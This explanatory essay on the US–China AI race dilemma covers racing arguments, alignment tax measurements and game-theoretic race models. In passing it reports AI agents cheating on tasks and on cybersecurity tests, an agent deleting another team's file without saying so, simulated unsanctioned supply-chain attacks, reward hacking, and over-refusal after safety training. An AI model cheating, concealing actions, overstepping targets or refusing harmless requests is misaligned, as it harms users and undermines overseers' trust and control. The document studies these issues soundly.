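# The AI Race Dilemma: What Waiting for Alignment Costs, and Whether the Winner Would Dominate for Good

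## The argument for racing and the assumptions it needs

The AI race dilemma is the choice a government or company faces when it builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with a rival close behind. Making the technology safe takes time, and the rival may use that time to pull ahead. Some people conclude that the leader should not wait, because the first to build sufficiently powerful AI will hold lasting power over everyone else. Others reply that a developer in a hurry may build a system that nobody can control, in which case it will matter little who built it first. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI development.

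### The terms of the debate

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they reward the system for good behaviour, and the reward stands in for what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. A capable system may find a way to earn the reward that its trainers never meant. It may also behave well in training for reasons its trainers do not know, and then act quite differently outside the training environment. Loss of control would result if such a system became so powerful that people could no longer correct or stop it. The alignment tax is the extra time or money an aligned system requires, or the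 capability it gives up, compared with an unaligned one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A few writers think it already exists, and many more expect it within a decade. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

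An intelligence explosion might connect the two. This is very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems would do better research, which would yield still better systems, and the loop could extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Writers also call this a fast or hard takeoff. It could change how much a lead matters, where a lead is the time a follower, at its own pace, would need to reach the leader's present level. A lead of a few months may matter little when progress is ordinary, but it might matter more during an intelligence explosion.

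The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a lead large enough to settle the contest for good a "decisive strategic advantage". A competitor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This requires far more than having the best army or the richest economy.

### The argument and the people who make it

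With these terms in hand, the argument for racing goes like this:

1. The first country to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain decisive power over all the others.
2. A rival is close behind the leader.
3. Safety work takes time, and the rival can use that time to catch up or overtake.
4. Therefore the leader cannot spare the time for safety work.

The three premises justify racing only if AI built in a hurry will obey its makers, the rival will keep going whatever the leader does, and the rival's victory would be worse than the risks of haste. Someone who doubts any of these assumptions could accept all three premises and still prefer to wait.

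Talk of an AI race is older than the claim that the winner would control the world. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, traced the history in early 2025 in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. In 2020 a House Armed Services Committee report urged the United States to win the AI race with China. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Such statements left it unclear whether the winner would gain control of the world or a share of the market. The claim about world control became prominent only in 2024, largely through two essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace*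 that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, even if temporary, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use the lead to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that took its side.

In November 2024 the argument for racing reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of economic relations with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to provide the money. They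 also asked for a "DX" rating for the goods that AI development depends on, a defence label that would give the project national priority. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who has since become vice chair, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover", and invoked the Apollo programme.

The commissioners' definition of AGI conflated systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain with systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second description is close to superintelligence, and it is much easier to see how superintelligence might give a country decisive power than how a machine on a par with skilled workers would.

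Their evidence of a close rival was thin as well. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quoted the report as putting the two countries "neck and neck", but the phrase covered critical and emerging technologies in general. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commissioners cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz himself thought the Chinese leadership cared mostly about particular applications of AI. Late in 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on a race to superintelligence. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights", from the chips to the finished models. A country can want that control for commercial and military reasons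 without trying to reach AGI first, so the chapter's subject does not show that China is racing towards AGI.

President Donald Trump put the argument briefly in a July 2026 television interview, saying that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, 2026, *Trump says US must win AI race*). He accepted some guardrails but wanted "to do as little as possible". On 13 September a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down, as Amodei had urged the day before and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He then repeated the slogan in capitals on social media.

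As in this exchange, people typically use the argument to answer a question about safety with a point about China. Trump did not say what the winner would win or what it would then do. Altman had cited the Chinese threat as an argument against regulation in 2023, but now drew the opposite conclusion from it. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

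### Scott Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the word "race" in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. He first supposes that AI is an ordinary transformative technology, about as important as electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world and Menlo Park did not become "a second Rome". Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded companies that still matter, but Toyota and Tesla matter just as much. The computer came from a long series of small improvements, and chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan. All developed countries ended up with all three technologies, and the balance of power stayed roughly the same, except perhaps briefly, when British machines were breaking the German Enigma code.

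Nuclear weapons are the exception in Alexander's comparison, because a country either has them or does not. No inferior kind of nuclear weapon destroys half a city, so when the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs. When it built stealth bombers, its rivals' planes were only slightly worse and less stealthy. Alexander considers AI more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind would still have AI, though somewhat weaker.

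AI would be like the atomic bomb only if systems began improving themselves at enormous speed once they passed some threshold. A country whose rival was six months ahead might then find overnight that the rival had fusion power and starships. There really would be a race to lose in that case, but alignment also looks most hopeless there. Developers ordinarily find and correct the faults in one version before they build the next, and they couldn't do that if a system went overnight from slightly above human level to something like godlike power. Everyone Alexander knows who believes in such a fast jump also expects disaster.

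This is the basis of his charge that racers want to "have it both ways". They wave alignment away because AI is just another technology, and then refuse to delay for alignment because the country must win. But if AI is just another technology, a delay costs little, and a country that falls behind can copy or steal what it lacks. If the first developer takes everything, its most urgent need is for the AI to do what it is told. Alexander does accept one reason to race. If careful developers knew how to align AI and careless ones were about to build something dangerous, the careful ones should get there first, although he would rather see everyone cooperate on the solution. (He also doubts that it would matter much which leader won, so long as the AI stayed aligned.)

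The objection is a good one, but AI could matter far more than electric light did without an overnight takeoff. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling of AI could well bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would be worth twenty years of progress at the old speed, and an air force twenty years out of date is at a serious disadvantage. Developers would still have weeks or months to test each version before the next. Alexander's examples are also single inventions, whereas the Industrial Revolution as a whole shifted power towards the countries that industrialised first. Rendall and colleagues think AGI could be at least as consequential.

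Later events also count against his doubt that AI would soon speed up its own development, which he held because computing power seemed to be the limit. By 2026 AI agents played a crucial part in writing the software behind new AI, and Amodei gave "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" as a reason to slow down. Someone can still argue for racing if they believe both that AI will be decisive and that alignment will turn out to be manageable, but they can't defend dismissing alignment on the grounds that AI is nothing special.

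### Where the case for racing is strongest

The argument for racing depends on two separate unknowns. One is whether AI will give its first developer decisive power. The other is whether alignment is easy enough that even a developer in a hurry ends up with a system that obeys.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is decisive** | The first developer controls its AI and can dominate its rivals. The case for racing is strongest here. | The first developer may build something that nobody controls. Haste endangers the winner along with everyone else. |
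| **AI is not decisive** | Countries compete as they did over cars and computers. A late start costs money and some military edge, and the follower catches up. | Unreliable systems do damage, possibly on a vast scale, and speed wins no lasting prize. Waiting costs comparatively little. |

Even in the top left cell, the argument for racing supports less than its advocates sometimes want it to. If alignment is easy, the necessary safety work should be short, so skipping it saves little time. Most of that time would be spent on checking, and nobody can know that a check is unnecessary before doing it. In this cell, the argument instead supports speeding up everything else, such as building data centres and power plants.

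The top right cell worries critics of racing most. Max Tegmark, a physicist whom Mateusz quotes, calls a competition under these conditions a "suicide race", because both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. A racer can answer that the rival will cross it anyway, and that a somewhat more careful leader is still better than a careless one. That reply is fair, and close to what Alexander concedes. But it only justifies getting ahead to spend the extra time on alignment, which the original argument ruled out.

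The bottom row is not safe either. Mateusz points out that an AI system might be able to overturn or badly destabilise human civilisation even if it could not rearrange the world in one country's favour.

### Four theses behind the race

Mateusz separates the claim that "AI is decisive" into four theses, which advocates of racing usually conflate. He states them for the United States because most of the advocacy is American.

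- The theoretical thesis: it is possible to develop AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- The beneficial hegemony thesis: other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country to gain that advantage.
- The practical thesis: the United States can build such AI in present technological, social and political conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment.
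- The race thesis: trying to build it is the best bet for making American values dominate the future, even if the attempt provokes rivals or allies to react against it.

The theoretical thesis leaves open how hard the technology would be to build, so a reader can accept it without accepting the practical thesis. Mateusz himself doubts the practical thesis, partly because the United States did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite being far more powerful. He also treats Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term, which seems hasty, because Amodei's "robust military superiority" could stop well short of complete world domination. A racer who means only superiority has an easier claim to defend, but the argument loses its urgency because coming second would no longer mean losing everything.

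Alignment is not on the list by name, but it is part of the practical thesis, because an AI that ignores American instructions gives the United States no advantage. Someone who finds it obvious that America could build the AI first may be assuming, without noticing, that America could also control it.

The race thesis depends on how other countries respond. A plan that looks good for one country in isolation may turn out badly once others react. The Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear arsenal. If the United States started a project to gain decisive power, China might try to obstruct it, start a matching project or, in the extreme case, attack before it succeeded. A race can leave both countries worse off, even if one ends up stronger relative to the other. Advocates commonly answer that China will race in any case, so American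 restraint would gain nothing. That is a powerful reply if true, but the Commission offered no evidence that China intends to race. An American programme might also create the race it was supposed to win. Mateusz notes that the original Manhattan Project was top secret, whereas the Commission published its call for a new one where the Chinese Communist Party could read it.

Most of the steps in the argument are empirical. Evidence can bear on whether decisive AI is possible and how soon, how close the rival is, how long safety work takes, whether systems built in a hurry obey, and how China would react, even where the available evidence is poor. The beneficial hegemony thesis is chiefly a claim about values. Mateusz observes that its defenders tend to leave open whom American dominance would be good for, and when pressed they name either democratic values or humanity in general. The thesis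 is also partly empirical, because it depends on how a government would behave once nobody could check it. The race thesis combines empirical claims and values too. It defines success as the dominance of American values, so a person who cared more about human survival could agree that racing helps those values dominate and still oppose racing.

A little arithmetic keeps the two kinds of claim apart. Let *p* be the amount by which racing lowers the probability that a rival gains decisive power, and *q* the amount by which it raises the probability of loss of control. Let *R* stand for how much worse a rival's dominance would be than an American win, and *C* for how much worse loss of control would be. If we leave out the risk of war, racing is the better choice only when

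*p* × *R* > *q* × *C*.

The probabilities *p* and *q* are questions of fact, even if they are hard to estimate, while *R* and *C* depend on what a person cares about. Someone who thinks loss of control is ten times as bad as Chinese dominance should support racing only if it cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by more than ten percentage points for each point it adds to the chance of losing control. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should support racing whenever that reduction is larger than the added risk.

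## How much time and capability safety work costs

Advocates of racing say that the leader cannot spare the time for safety work. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the alignment tax, meaning the time and capability a developer gives up to do that work. If the tax is small, a country can do the work and still come first. Some writers go further and think that alignment makes a developer faster, in which case even someone who cared only about winning should want more of it.

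### What counts as part of the tax

In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes alignment to mean only that a system is trying to do what people want. How well it succeeds is a matter of competence, which may well improve with time anyway. The alignment tax therefore includes what it takes to make sure a medical AI is trying to help the patient, but not what it takes to teach it more medicine.

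markovial and Dakara, two contributors to the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, describe the extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs just as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, and the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI at all. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. The argument for racing needs it to lie there too. At zero there is no delay to worry about, and at the maximum no amount of speed will produce a system that its makers control.

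The tax can also change. Christiano discusses ways to reduce it, such as designing algorithms that are easier to align from the start, or finding ways to align existing ones without making them worse. A developer that spends time on this research once may then lose less time and capability on every later system. If it publishes the results, its rivals lose less too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much safety work goes into one release. It covers safety training, safeguards that act while the model answers, monitoring after launch, restricted access to some capabilities, and outside experts' tests of whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

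These costs affect a race in different ways:

- **Researchers and compute.** People and chips that work on safety could be making the model more capable instead. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of an economic model of AI competition, treats this as a budget that each developer splits between safety and performance.
- **Delayed releases.** These cost revenue, but a developer can use an unreleased model in its own research, so a late release need not mean slower progress. A delay to training does.
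- **Weaker performance.** Safety training may leave the model worse at other tasks.
- **Refused requests.** A cautious model turns away some harmless questions along with the dangerous ones. The users bear most of this cost.
- **Monitoring.** The developer pays for this for as long as people use the model, and the bill grows with the number of users.

Release delays can be short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026 to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access within days, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. A few days make little difference even in a close race, so the argument that safety work would make a developer lose the race depends on a longer delay or a loss of capability.

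### Delays that stay the same and delays that grow

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as varying with the capability of the technology, whereas most discussions assume it has a single size. Each level of capability requires some level of safety to avert the danger, and one can measure both by the resources they take. A tax of 10% means spending a dollar on safety for every ten dollars spent on capability.

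Some problems have lasting solutions, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals, which add very little overhead. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because each advance in computing gives attackers something new to attack. Cotton-Barratt expects a typical dangerous technology to involve both kinds of problem. Its safety tax starts low while the technology is too weak to do much harm, peaks while much of the safety research remains undone, and then settles at some long-run level.

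He thinks that whether competitors will manage to meet the safety tax depends mostly on how high it peaks. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to live with. If safety ever needs a thousand times as much investment as capability, meeting the tax will take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is also harder to meet than a gradual one. For AI, he guesses that the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, today's tax is a poor guide to what it will be when the race would matter most.

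For a race, the question is how these costs translate into months. Suppose that two developers are equally good and that each needs six months to build a new generation of models. One of them also does safety work that holds up everything else. Its total delay after *n* generations depends on the kind of problem it faces:

- If a one-off project takes *D* months, the delay is *D*, however many generations follow.
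- If each generation needs *d* months, the delay is *n* × *d*.
- If the first generation needs *d* months and each one after it needs twice as long as the last, the delay is *d* × (2ⁿ − 1).

A developer could truthfully say at the start that safety work will take "a few months" and still fall years behind, depending on whether the work recurs and grows. A single six-month project leaves the developer six months behind permanently. One month of work per generation adds up to six months after six generations and a year after twelve. If the work starts at one month and doubles with each generation, the total after six generations is 63 months, or more than five years.

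During an intelligence explosion, the same delay would slow development proportionally more. A month of testing adds a sixth to the time between models if each takes six months to develop, but doubles it if each takes one month. The delay might be smaller if AI also sped up testing, or if researchers could test one model while training the next. But Cotton-Barratt points out that some safety work may only make sense once systems have reached a given level of capability.

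### What safety training does to test scores

Researchers have measured lost performance better than the other drawbacks of safety work. In 2022, OpenAI reported such a loss, known as an alignment tax, for InstructGPT, an early model it trained on human feedback. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), later work found that such training could make models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

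Recent studies look at reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In three of these studies, researchers tested an open model, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and tested it again.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained the model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They tried two datasets, one with a short, fixed line of thought followed by a flat refusal and one with long reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, used a smaller version of the same model. They suspected that safety training reduced its capability because another model or a person had written the training text in a style unlike its own, so they had the model reword the safety examples before training it on them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in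 *SAVeR²*, mixed the safety examples with problems in math, coding and other subjects, and rewarded the model for doing well on both.

| Study | Model and safety training | General score, before and after | Safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | harmful answers: 60.4% → 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, long reasoning | 63.4 → 56.3 | harmful answers: 60.4% → 30.8% |
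| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | safe answers: 38.3% → 99.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, the same refusals, reworded | 57.8 → 48.7 | safe answers: 38.3% → 96.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B, mixed training | 65.5 → 64.8 | average safety score: 44.0 → 92.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B, mixed training | 73.4 → 73.8 | average safety score: 65.8 → 94.3 |

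The three teams used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a study.

The worst losses are severe. Safety training with the short refusals lowered s1.1-32B's score to 32.5, below the 40.8 that the model scored before its makers taught it to reason, so it lost more than the reasoning training had added. The safety training took only about ten minutes on eight Nvidia chips, so computing time is clearly not the main drawback here.

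The ratio of ability lost to safety gained also varies between models. When Huang and colleagues used the long-reasoning data on a model from DeepSeek, it lost only one point on a test of graduate-level science, but its share of harmful answers fell just from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the same test and became no safer.

The later results suggest that much of the loss comes from crude methods. Xie and colleagues recovered 30 of the 39 lost points just by having the model reword its training examples, though safety fell by about three points. They also found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively. That makes sense if the model can already recognize harmful requests and only needs to be shown that it should refuse them.

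Sun and colleagues went after the conflict directly. Training changes a model in many small steps, and for each step one can calculate the direction that would most improve safety, *s*, and the direction that would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, so that their inner product ⟨*s*, *r*⟩ is negative, the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (⟨*s*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²) × *r*.

This removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee holds only approximately, because the steps are not infinitely small. Without the correction, the 7B model scored about 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test.

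Safety training did make that model refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that look dangerous. Before safety training it wrongly refused 4.7% of them, and afterwards it refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.3%. The version in the table, which kept almost all its general ability, appears to be the one that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores match. Ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals, since most requests don't look dangerous. Still, someone who saw only the general scores would conclude that safety training had done the model almost no harm.

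All this is good evidence that the tax on refusal training can be low, at least for small and medium-sized open models. It is much weaker evidence about the alignment tax as a whole. These studies measure whether a model refuses to help a person do harm. They do not measure whether it would pursue goals of its own if it got the chance, which is what loss of control is about. (Whether current methods can prevent that at all is a separate question from what they cost.)

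### The claim that alignment wins the race

In 2023, a year before he wrote the essay that did much to spread the idea of a decisive AI race, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment might be the key to winning it. He expected that the hardest part of getting AGI into use could be showing that it was safe. He thought companies could not deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity, because the press, employees, boards and governments would resist, much as societies that had ignored covid in early 2020 shut down a few weeks later. Even an AI with a far smaller problem, such as not reliably following the law, would be hard to use across the economy. He concluded that a developer that wanted to beat China should invest heavily in an alignment method good enough to convince nearly everyone.

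The campaign group Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. It argues that if a government asks such a system to hack an enemy's servers, the AI may hack the government's own instead, so it would not matter if China built one first. But several of the group's examples, such as chatbots that invent peace treaties, are failures of competence in Christiano's sense, which developers would try to fix anyway. A misaligned system could also be useful for a long time before it did anything disastrous, or could harm other countries as well as its maker's.

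Alignment that weakens an AI can still make it more useful by reducing the time people spend checking its work. Suppose an AI does ten hours of an engineer's work, but she needs eight hours to check it. She saves two hours. If alignment reduced the AI's output to nine hours of work but cut the checking to three, she would save six. The measured alignment tax would be 10%, but the AI would save her three times as much time.

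Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker where the race is most dangerous. Public pressure can keep a product off the market, but it has much less effect on a system that a company uses only for its own research or that an army uses in secret, and those uses are the most likely to give a country decisive power. He also conceded that society might respond badly or ineffectively. And if a developer only has to convince people that its AI is safe, it may find that easier than making the AI safe.

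### What the cheating figures can show

If unreliable AI is hard to use, reliability should be worth money now. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison that seems relevant. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and never mentioned it.

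The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. That fits the view that reliability and capability go together, and it is hard to reconcile with a very large alignment tax. But unreliability did not keep Gemini 3.8 Flash off the market. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026) presented it as a model for agents' work, where cheating matters. This shows that buyers and regulators currently tolerate a lot of unreliability, but it does not refute Aschenbrenner, who was writing about far more dangerous systems.

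Neither side can conclude much more than this from the figures, because the two models differ in too many other ways. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, about eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. The companies used different data, methods and amounts of compute, and the scores do not measure how much either spent on alignment. OpenAI may do well because alignment made its models better, or because it has enough money for both alignment and capability.

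The differences within each company are also large. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from November, cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. With only 25 scenarios, small gaps may be due to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too big to be chance, but it shouldn't be read as a gap between two companies' approaches to safety, because it compares only one model from each.

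The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that an earlier version of Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than older OpenAI models did. Some evidence suggests that alignment training affects such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute has concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on how capable it is. But training that reduces cheating could still take extra time or make a model less capable.

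To settle this question, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same total budget, once with serious alignment work and once without, and compare how much usable work each version did. The safety tax studies come close because they compare a model with itself, but they count correct answers to test questions. Raw scores can badly overstate what agents can do, because agents sometimes pass by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. If alignment training stopped the cheating and changed nothing else, the average score would fall by about 15 points, which would look like a large safety tax even though the models had lost no real ability.

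## Why rivals cut safety even when both would prefer not to

Even when the alignment tax is low, a developer may skip safety work it is able to do, because it expects a rival to skip it and does not want to fall behind. Researchers study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own, and a race can have one that every player dislikes.

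### How a race trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

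A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore equals *R*/*C* in the earlier inequality, so someone who thinks loss of control is ten times as bad as a rival's victory has an enmity of 0.1.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

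- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *e* if the AI works, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *µ* is the range of capabilities, *e* is the enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. If that ratio exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. A wide range of capabilities makes it less likely, because cutting safety then seldom changes who wins.

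If everyone's capability is public, the safety level depends on the gap *Δ* between the best team and the next. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which is then its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the runner-up, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is therefore *Δ*/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is half as great, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

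The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1, so that capability varies as much as safety can:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These numbers are not forecasts, but in every column disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it cannot win otherwise, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the circumstances. For example, with two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities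 are public.

Adding more teams to the race nearly always makes it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reduced the problem to two countries with two options each. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country chooses between a cautious strategy and an accelerated one that puts less into managing risk. They choose once, without knowing what the other will do, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The result depends on four numbers:

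- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is a cautious country's chance of being first against an accelerating one. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the expected cost to each country if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

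If its rival is cautious, a country can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* by also being cautious, or (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* by accelerating. It therefore does better by accelerating when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the gain from a better chance of winning, is larger than *c*.

If a country does better by accelerating while its rival is cautious than by being cautious too, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had been cautious. If a country does better by matching its rival's caution, the game is a coordination game. Each country prefers to be cautious if it expects the other to be, but will accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate.

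Suppose that *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3. The threshold is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The payoffs look like this for a cost below the threshold and for one above it:

| | Both cautious | One cautious, one accelerating | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 (dilemma) | 60 each | 34 for the cautious, 66 for the other | 50 each |
| *c* = 30 (coordination) | 60 each | 14 for the cautious, 46 for the other | 30 each |

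When *c* is 10, a country can raise its payoff from 60 to 66 by accelerating while its rival stays cautious. Both countries have this incentive, and if both accelerate, each gets 50. When *c* is 30, accelerating alone would lower a country's payoff from 60 to 46, so neither wants to go first. But if a country expects its rival to accelerate, it gets 30 by accelerating too and only 14 by staying cautious, so the fear that a rival will accelerate can be enough to start the race. An agreement is much easier to keep when *c* is 30, because each country only needs to be convinced that the other will keep it.

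Governments that believe alignment is easy will estimate a lower *c*, which can turn a solvable coordination problem into a dilemma. Suppose a failed AGI would reduce each country's payoff by 300. A government that puts the chance of failure at 10% estimates *c* at 30 and is willing to be cautious if its rival is. A government that puts the chance at 3% estimates *c* at 9 and accelerates. If both governments assume 3% but the true chance is 10%, they race expecting a payoff of 51 each, when the expected payoff is really 30. Each could have had 60 if both had been cautious.

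The alignment tax also matters here because it affects *x*. If safety work hardly slows a country down, its chance of winning stays close to one half. At *x* = 0.45, the threshold in the example falls from 16 to 4, and countries that see only a modest danger can cooperate. Research that speeds up safety work therefore saves its users time and gives their rivals less to gain by skipping that work.

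### When rivals can respond to each other

Governments and companies often revise their plans, so a country that accelerates this year may face a response next year. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation with a threat. The simplest is a "grim trigger", in which each country stays cautious until the other accelerates and then accelerates for good. This can work if nobody knows which round will be the last and the players care enough about the future. If they know which round is last, both accelerate in that round because no punishment can follow. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

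AGI weakens the threat because it arrives only once, and the game then ends. A country that accelerates may reach AGI before its rival has reacted, and the punishment never comes. Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. If intermediate progress is worth the same to both countries whatever they choose, the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive for the grim trigger reduces to

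*c* > *h* × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

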